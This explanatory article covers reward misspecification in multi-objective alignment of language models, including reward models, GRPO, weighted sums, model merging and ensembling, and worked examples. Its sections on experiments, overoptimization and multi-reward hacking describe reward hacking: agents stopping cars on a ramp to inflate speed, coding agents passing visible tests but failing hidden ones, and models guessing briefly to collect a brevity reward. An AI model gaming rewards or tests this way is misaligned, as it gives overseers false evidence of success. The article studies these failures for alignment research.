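# Reward Misspecification in Multi-Objective Alignment, and How Model Merging and Ensembling Try to Reduce It

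## How models are trained on several rewards at once

Multi-objective alignment means training an AI model, usually a large language model, to do well on several measures of good behaviour at once. For example, a chat assistant should be helpful but refuse to help plan a robbery, and a summary should be both complete and faithful to its source. Developers turn each goal into a reward, which is a number that a program or another model assigns to a response, and then train the model to earn higher rewards. The reward is only a proxy for what people want, and researchers call it misspecified when the behaviour it ranks best differs from the one people would rank best. With several rewards, developers must also guess how much each should count. Model merging and ensembling both combine several trained networks to try to reduce the harm from misspecification. They build on the ordinary procedure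 for training on a single reward.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model writes a response to a prompt one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution. The model as a whole is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to every possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. Before reward training, the model learns from a large body of text and usually from examples of good responses.

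Most people can say which of two answers is better, though few could write a formula for a good answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how about 40 contractors ranked responses for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on such comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response.

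The next step is to find scores that would explain those choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. The reward model *r* is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)), where *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred response, and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the other response. The loss is large when the other response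 has the higher score and close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it.

Reward models often fail to predict which response a person will prefer. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups, the reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose judgments were in the training data, and 69.6% of the choices of labelers whose judgments were not. Some of the errors presumably come from disagreement among the labelers rather than faults in the models.

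### Raising the score without drifting too far

Reinforcement learning now changes the policy so that its responses score higher. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here *D* is the set of training prompts, *y* is a response drawn from the policy π, and 𝔼 is the average over such draws, so the first term is the average score. In the second term, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses the reference policy would rarely produce. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is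 penalised.

The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it has seen. Rafailov and colleagues give this reason, and add that the penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They show what the best possible policy under this objective looks like:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

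Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a response about seven times more likely relative to other responses. With β = 0.1, it makes the response about 22,000 times more likely. A scoring mistake of one point gets the same boost as a real improvement of one point.

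Computing this policy directly would require summing over every possible response, so training approximates it by trial and error. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward.

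*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped that second network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that work. To compute a response's "advantage", GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so each response is judged only against the others in its group. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one answer in four is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, a correct answer's advantage is three times as large as a wrong answer's, with the opposite sign.

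### Why one score becomes several

A single reward model has to represent everything people care about with one number. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found this difficult in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected two sets of comparisons. In one, workers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful response; in the other, they tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had simply learned nothing about harm would be right half the time; these models did worse because the features that made an answer look helpful were often the ones that made it harmful.

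The same experiments also show that a single score can sometimes handle both objectives. Reward models trained on a mixture of both sets learned to reward help where it was appropriate and a polite refusal where it was not, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. But the trade-off between the objectives is hard to see when it depends on the make-up of the data. With separate rewards, a developer can see the trade-off and change the balance without collecting new comparisons.

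*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) scored summaries with one reward model that focused on completeness and another that checked factuality. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) scores summaries with two reward models for quality and one for faithfulness to the source, and it scores assistants on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. In mathematics and programming, short programs often compute the rewards instead of learned models. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each solution a separate score of 0 or 1 for correctness, conciseness and clear step-by-step reasoning. Length matters because every extra word takes computing time, and rewarding correctness alone does not encourage a model to stop early.

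### The weighted sum and the Pareto front

Reinforcement learning needs one number to maximize. Turning several rewards into one is called scalarization, and the most common way is a weighted sum:

$$R_w(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

The preference weights *w*<sub>i</sub> determine how much each objective counts. *R*<sub>w</sub> replaces *r* in the objective above, and the KL penalty is unchanged. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the usual practice with GRPO is to add up each response's rewards and then compare the totals within the group.

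The table shows scores from 0 to 10 for four imaginary policies on two objectives. The last three columns give the weighted sum for three choices of preference weights, with the weight on helpfulness first.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
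| D | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

B is better than D on both objectives, so nobody who cares about these objectives should choose D. Moving between any two of A, B and C gains on one objective and loses on the other. These three policies form the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that maximizing a weighted sum always produces a policy on the front if all the weights are positive. This is not guaranteed if a weight is zero. With no weight on harmlessness, for example, a policy as helpful as A but even more harmful would tie with A.

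The converse fails. B is on the front, but to beat A it needs a weight on helpfulness below 3/7, and to beat C it needs one above 4/7, so no preference weights select it. On a chart with one objective on each axis, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set the line's slope. Maximizing the sum means sliding the line outward until it touches the last available point. B is never that point because it sits in a dent between A and C. Lu and colleagues state the general fact that a weighted sum can find only points on the convex part of the front, where it bulges outward. If B scored 6 on both objectives, it would lie beyond the line from A to C and would win for every weight on helpfulness between 3/7 and 4/7.

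It is unclear how much this matters for language models. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies can act at random, the set of attainable average scores is convex, meaning it has no dents, so weighted sums can reach the whole front. For example, a policy that tosses a coin at each prompt and answers like A on heads and like C on tails averages 5.5 on both objectives and beats B. Language models also draw their responses at random, but Lu and colleagues still expect dents, because training changes a network's parameters, and average scores depend on those parameters in a highly non-linear way. The two positions seem compatible, because the theorem covers all random policies, whereas a training run can reach only those that a particular network and algorithm can produce.

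The coin-tosser would serve someone who wanted B poorly, since each of its answers is either risky or unhelpful. That person's preferences may not fit a weighted sum. Suppose a hospital wants the most helpful assistant whose harmlessness is at least 4. It should pick B from the table, but no preference weights express that request. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) had warned that linear weighting is not always adequate for what users prefer. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers often use non-linear functions for this reason, although this makes the algorithms more complicated. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), the policies worth keeping are those on the convex hull if the user's utility is a positively weighted sum, and those on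 the full Pareto front if it can be any increasing function.

### One training run for each choice of weights

As Rame and colleagues describe it, the standard way to offer several trade-offs between rewards is to run a complete reinforcement learning job for each of several sets of preference weights. Once a user's preferences are known, the developer tests the finished policies on held-out prompts and selects the one that best serves those preferences. That policy then answers the user's requests.

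Training a separate model for each combination of reward weights takes many runs. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, two rewards allow 11 combinations, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001. Coarser steps are risky because a small change in preferences can lead to a very different policy. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also criticizes existing pipelines for needing retraining for each choice of weights. The provider must then evaluate, store and serve the large model that each run produces. No provider could afford to do this for a product with many users who each want a different balance.

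People also don't know their weights beforehand. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, asks for weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and gets a model that doesn't behave as they intended. They propose a small portfolio of policies instead. A policy trained for one set of weights is often nearly optimal for many neighbouring sets, so a finite portfolio can give every user a weighted sum within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. This cuts the waste considerably, but the upper bound on the portfolio's size still grows exponentially with the number of rewards, and each policy may still take a full training run.

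### Merging and ensembling

Model merging makes one network out of several by averaging their parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what a network computes. (Parameters are also called weights, but they are different from preference weights.) Given networks with parameters θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>n</sub>, the merged network has parameters λ<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>n</sub>θ<sub>n</sub>, where the λ's are positive or zero and sum to one. The networks need the same architecture so that each parameter has a counterpart in the others. The merged network takes no more compute to run than a single model. Rame and colleagues report that merging works when the networks start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it during training, but fails for networks trained from scratch. Averaging two good networks could produce a useless one because a network's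 output is not a linear function of its parameters.

Ensembling keeps all the networks, runs each on the same input, and combines their outputs with a simple rule, most often the mean. The models can differ in architecture, and their parameters don't need to be close together. Running five models takes about five times as much computation as running one. When the parameters are close, merging approximates ensembling. Rame and colleagues compared the two methods on image captioning and found that averaging two networks' predictions did somewhat better than averaging their parameters, but took twice as much computation to run.

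Developers can use merging and ensembling in three ways when training on several rewards. First, they can train one policy per reward and merge the policies' parameters into what Rame and colleagues call a rewarded soup. Changing the λ's then changes the trade-off between rewards without another training run. Second, they can train several reward models for the same objective and average their scores for each response, in the hope that the models' mistakes differ and partly cancel. Third, they can average the parameters of those reward models and score every response with the merged model, which is meant to reduce the same mistakes but requires running only one model.

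## How a wrong or missing reward shifts the trade-off

A developer can correct the preference weights to undo a reward error that changes only how much each objective counts, but no choice of weights can fix an error that changes how the model learns to meet an objective.

A reward can be misspecified even when the user knows what they want. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants an agent to press the switch that leads to a safe state but confuses it with the one that leads to an unsafe state. The supervisor can then write a reward that produces the opposite of the intended result.

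### Kinds of error

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts reward errors into three kinds, using road traffic as an example. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, because acceleration raises carbon emissions. A reward is misweighted if it counts both goals but gives acceleration too little weight. It has the wrong ontology if it uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as the average speed of cars instead of the average commute time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right quantity over too small a domain, such as only highways, so that congestion moves to local streets.

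Training on several rewards makes three further errors important. An objective may be missing altogether. Two reward models may give scores on incompatible scales, so that equal weights don't give equal influence. Finally, one reward model may mix true quality with something irrelevant. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes this last error as

$$r = a\,q + (1-a)\,s$$

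where *q* is the true quality of a response, *s* is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and *a*, between 0 and 1, says how well the reward model is aligned. Length is a typical *s*: if raters usually preferred the longer answer because it contained more information, a reward model may learn to reward length itself.

The categories overlap. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as wrong ontology, although the reward is missing an objective. A wholly wrong ontology is also the extreme case of Gans's formula, where *a* = 0. Some failures arise even when each reward is sound, and these need separate treatment.

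### An illustration: dividing a fixed effort

The following example is invented, but it allows an exact price for each error. A team has a fixed amount of training effort to divide among several objectives. Objective *i* gets the share *x*<sub>i</sub>, the shares sum to 1, and the true utility is

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i \log x_i$$

where the *w*<sub>i</sub> are the true preference weights and the logarithm is natural. The logarithm gives diminishing returns: raising a share from 1% to 2% adds as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. A little more effort on objective *i* adds utility at the rate *w*<sub>i</sub>/*x*<sub>i</sub>. At the best split these rates must be equal, since otherwise moving effort would help, so the best shares are the weights themselves.

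If the team trains on proxy weights *v*<sub>i</sub>, the same argument gives shares equal to *v*<sub>i</sub>. The loss in true utility is then

$$U(w) - U(v) = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{v_i} = \mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, v)$$

This is the same KL divergence as in the training objective, but between two sets of weights instead of two policies. A loss of *L* is as bad as wasting a fraction 1 − e<sup>−*L*</sup> of the effort and dividing the rest correctly.

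In the table, helpfulness and harmlessness each have a true weight of 0.5, except in the last two rows, which add honesty and give each objective a true weight of one third.

| Error | Proxy reward | Useful effort per objective | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight misweighting | Weights 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Misweighting | Weights 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.223 |
| Incompatible scales | Equal weights, but helpfulness scores run four times too large | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.223 |
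| Spurious feature | Harmlessness model with *a* = 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.255 |
| Wrong ontology | Counts warnings as harmlessness; half of that effort does real good | 0.5 / 0.25 | 0.347 |
| Wrong scope | Checks harmlessness only in English | 0.5 / 0.5 in English, 0.025 elsewhere | 0.415 |
| Near omission | Weight 0.01 on honesty, 0.495 on each other objective | 0.495 / 0.495 / 0.01 | 0.905 |
| Omission | No reward for honesty | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | Unbounded |

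The scope row assumes that harmlessness matters as much in other languages as in English, and that a twentieth of the effort spent on English carries over to them. In the spurious-feature row, the missing 0.2 goes into making answers longer.

Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are badly wrong, but the resulting loss is no more than that from wasting 20% of the effort. Nearly omitting an objective is equivalent to wasting about 60%. Slightly wrong weights cause only a tiny loss because the loss grows with the square of the error, but the loss keeps increasing as an objective's share approaches zero.

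The rows also differ in whether a developer could remove the loss by changing the weights. The right weights remove the whole loss from misweighting or a difference in scale. But in the rows for the spurious feature and the wrong ontology, equal weights are already the best available, and the loss remains. Putting more weight on harmlessness would increase length or warnings along with harmlessness, and would leave less effort for helpfulness. This limits what a rewarded soup can do, since its user can adjust only the balance between the rewards it was trained on.

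Scale errors are easy to make because a reward model's units don't measure importance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores depends on how many people agree about the comparison, not on how much it matters. If raters agree more about harm than about helpfulness, a plain sum will favour harmlessness for that reason alone. Scales can also differ when programmatic rewards are combined with learned ones. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes adding rubric scores of 0 or 1 to the raw output of a reward model, which can take any value. To correct this, it measures the spread of each reward on the model's answers before reinforcement learning starts and rescales with those fixed numbers, because statistics recomputed during training shift as the policy changes. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalizes each objective, and notes that PPO is sensitive to reward scale too. Rescaling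 gives the weights a definite meaning, but someone still has to decide whether one standard deviation of harmlessness should count as much as one of helpfulness.

In the illustration, shares change smoothly with the weights. A language model's output can change more abruptly, because the model chooses among separate responses. Gans shows that as the penalty β shrinks, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the response that is best for the training weights. If the true weights favour a different response, the policy almost never produces it. It would then be better to draw candidates from the original model and select among them with the right weights. His comparison assumes that the selector can always find the best candidate, which could take a great many samples if good answers are rare.

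### When an objective is missing

People leave objectives out of rewards for ordinary reasons. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to employment contracts, which rarely cover every case because foreseeing, writing and enforcing every clause would cost too much. It concludes that designers usually can't specify a perfect reward and should plan for an imperfect one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when such a gap causes an arbitrarily large loss of utility. In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes that a person cares about. Utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, stops all of them from being high at once, because *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy utility that depends on fewer than *L* attributes,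 and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a fixed state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would loosen the constraint and let the robot raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the world could not have settled. This outcome need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable.

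The second theorem adds two conditions under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. First, for any level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Second, the floor of some unmentioned attribute must be low enough for the chosen *u*. True utility then ends up at or below *u*, which can be any number.

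Because the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still trade away some of the unmentioned attribute for more of a mentioned one, provided that the floor allows it. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it must lie outside the set, where utility is below *u*. A robot that fully optimizes the proxy therefore has to leave the set. The converse also holds. Without compactness, there is some incomplete proxy and some path for which the loss is not guaranteed.

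The log-utility example satisfies these conditions if each attribute is the logarithm of a share. The floor is then the smallest share of effort that the omitted objective can receive. With three equally weighted objectives, omitting one lowers utility by 0.905 if the floor is 1% and by 1.67 if it is 0.1%, and the loss is unbounded if there is no floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Optimizing a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality raises true utility at first, but true utility then levels off and falls quickly. The same eventually happens with every possible pair of attributes.

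How far the theorem applies to language models depends mostly on two of its assumptions. The first is that every attribute competes with every other, but there is no evident reason why training a model to be helpful and brief would worsen its spelling. The second is that each attribute can fall very low. A KL penalty may prevent this in practice, because a model kept close to its reference policy retains many habits that the reward doesn't measure. The result is most worrying when an omitted objective conflicts directly with a rewarded one, as honesty can when the reward is user approval.

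The paper offers three remedies. First, if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, optimizing a proxy that matches true utility in the remaining attributes can only increase true utility, but it is hard to make a system preserve things nobody has listed. Second, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a minute gain, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. But if it never wastes resources, the person can reward the attributes that currently add the most utility relative to their use of the constraint, and revise the choice before the world has changed much. In the illustration, that quantity is *w*<sub>i</sub>/*x*<sub>i</sub>. At shares of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, it is 0.67 for the two favoured objectives and 33 for the neglected one, so the next reward should include the neglected one. The third remedy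 combines constancy with revision, and it leads to the best feasible state under some further assumptions about the shape of utility and the constraint.

A later theorem concerns the agent's capability rather than a particular missing attribute. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and fully optimizes a fixed proxy defined on outcomes. They give conditions under which the result is catastrophic unless the designer conveys an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

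### Experiments with flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues tested their classification in four simulated tasks: driving autonomous cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents on each, and scored the agents with the true reward. They then varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

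Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as the networks grew, and in four of these the drop was sudden, at a particular size. In the best-known case, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy was average speed instead of average commute time. Small networks let the controlled cars merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the controlled cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

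Misweighting did the least harm, lowering the true reward for one of four proxies. Wrong ontology lowered it for three of four, and wrong scope lowered it for the only proxy tested. Nine proxies are too few for a firm ranking, but the result agrees with the illustration, where moderately wrong weights do little harm. A proxy that was harmless in one setting could still do harm in another. The Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no damage as networks grew, but the true reward eventually fell when the agent trained for longer.

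Checking whether the proxies correlated with the true reward would not have exposed most of the bad ones, because the correlation was positive in every environment except the highway merge with average speed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same traffic simulation to explain why this check can mislead. The correlation describes only the situations that the original policy encounters, and human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. Optimization leads a policy into such rare situations if they score well, and the correlation breaks down there. The paper proposes penalizing policies for entering situations that the original policy rarely reaches.

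Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models became more capable. Later evidence from language models is mixed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters exploited a reward model to about the same extent. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, suggests the opposite trend to Pan's. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on hidden tests of the same program. Even the strongest models did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports hacking that appears only above a certain scale in one coding environment, which resembles the sudden shifts Pan and colleagues found.

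*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against inferring a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. In one benchmark it cites, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests the amount and kind of reward training may matter more than size. A more capable model can be better at both working out what the designer meant and finding loopholes, and its training determines which of these skills it uses.

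### How optimization enlarges a small error

A spurious feature in the reward can help a policy, or at least not harm it, under weak optimization but ruin it under strong optimization. Gans gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. The original model produces the first two with probability 49% each and the third with probability 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their spurious scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. With *a* = 0.6, the formula gives rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable response has the highest reward.

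The original model almost never writes that response, and the reward looks excellent because its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88. The table uses Gans's numbers in the formula for the optimal policy, which weights each response's original probability by exp(*r*/β).

| Penalty β | Probability of the worst response | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
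| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mainly replaces the mediocre second response with the good first one. Once little of the second is left, training can raise the reward further only by producing more of the third. The average reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see nothing wrong.

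Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall, known as overoptimization, in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its scores the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which served to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or with best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward closely followed

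$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

Here α and γ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They chose the curve's form from data with *n* up to 1,000, and that form correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller γ and so a later, higher peak. A KL penalty made training settle earlier but gave no better gold reward at the same distance, so it worked like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

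Two mechanisms explain the shape. Suppose first that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and each additional point of proxy reward brings only

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. But this fraction is never negative, so noise of this kind slows progress without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They had seen policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

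Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, moving further from the reference policy brings no reliable benefit. By this formula, doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take around a trillion comparisons. In their tests of the dependence on data, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted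 the peak rewards very well. Plain log *M* fitted almost equally well in some tests, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

When a policy is trained on several rewards, an error in one reward model also reduces improvement on the other objectives. Suppose that the true helpfulness and harmlessness of the initial policy's responses are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The training reward is their equally weighted sum, and the policy may move a KL divergence of 2 from the initial policy, about as far as picking the best of 19 samples. The optimal policy then raises both averages by 1.41. If the harmlessness model adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, each average rises by only 1.15 at the same divergence. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, 82% of the divergence goes into selecting for noise and each average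 rises by only 0.60, so helpfulness loses more than half of its improvement even though its own reward has no error.

The loss arises because the two objectives share one limit on how far the policy may move from the reference. If the developer fixed β instead, independent noise would leave the gain in helpfulness unchanged, but the policy would move further from the reference, where reward models are less reliable. Averaging several harmlessness models' scores would reduce the noise in either case, but only the part the models don't share.

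## How combining sound rewards can still defeat the main goal

Training can also go wrong when every reward measures what it should. Suppose one program accurately checks whether a model solved a maths problem, and another accurately checks whether the response is under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Users want answers that are both correct and brief, but a model trained on the sum of the two rewards may learn to guess in a few words. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the rule that combines the rewards.

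### A hard reward and an easy one

Their model has one prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward *P* is for the main goal, such as a correct answer. The auxiliary reward *A* is for something easier, such as a short answer. The policy can take a shortcut, which always earns *A*, or make a serious attempt, which usually earns *P*. A third action earns nothing, and training soon eliminates it. Compatibility, η, is the probability that a response earns both rewards. The primary success rate, ρ, is the probability that a serious attempt earns *P* when it doesn't earn both.

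| Action | Both rewards | Only *P* | Only *A* | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Serious attempt | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Let *f*(*P*, *A*) be the combined reward. Aggregation is symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves *f* unchanged, as with a plain sum, so that *f*(1, 0) = *f*(0, 1). Both actions earn *f*(1, 1) with probability η, and this part cancels when we compare them. In the remaining cases, the shortcut always earns the value of one success, while the serious attempt earns it only with probability ρ. The shortcut's expected advantage is therefore

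$$(1-\eta)\big[f(1,0)-\rho f(1,0)-(1-\rho)f(0,0)\big] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and one success counts for more than none. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a serious attempt earns *P* 91% of the time and *A* 10% of the time, for an expected sum of 1.01. The shortcut earns *P* 10% of the time and *A* every time, for an expected sum of 1.10. But if the true reward is 0.9*P* + 0.1*A*, the serious attempt has an expected value of 0.83 and the shortcut 0.19.

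Li and colleagues call it multi-reward hacking when every policy that maximizes the combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy it beats on the combined reward. Whether this happens depends on what the developer wants. If the true reward is *w*<sub>P</sub>*P* + *w*<sub>A</sub>*A*, the serious attempt has a higher true reward by (1 − η)(ρ*w*<sub>P</sub> − *w*<sub>A</sub>), so the sum causes hacking only if ρ*w*<sub>P</sub> > *w*<sub>A</sub>. A developer who valued brevity as much as correctness would accept the shortcut. To that extent the failure is ordinary misweighting, but here a modest difference in difficulty is enough to reverse the policy's behaviour completely.

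Their first theorem is that training with GRPO drives the probability of the shortcut to 1, even if the policy starts with mostly serious attempts. It assumes that aggregation is symmetric, that an extra success never lowers the combined reward, and that one success earns more than none. Both η and ρ must be below 1, and every action must start with positive probability. The theorem covers GRPO's average update, without sampling noise or a KL penalty. The proof relies on the fact that a response's standardized advantage never falls when its own reward rises. The shortcut's rewards are at least as good as the serious attempt's, so its average advantage is higher at every stage.

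The shortcut can take many updates to dominate. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a policy that starts by taking the shortcut 5% of the time and making a serious attempt 45% of the time needs about 10,000 updates before the shortcut's probability reaches 99%. The true reward rises at first because training replaces the useless third action with serious attempts. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, a policy with a different starting point needs a million updates, and a real training run could easily end before then.

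### The same failure in language models

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on hard maths problems for 500 steps, limiting responses to 512 tokens. In the brevity setting, the auxiliary reward was 1 for any response under 200 tokens. In the negative-answer setting, it was 1 for any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. This second reward is deliberately flawed, so only the brevity setting tests a combination of sound rewards.

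The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems for which at least one of four responses was correct.

| Training rule | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
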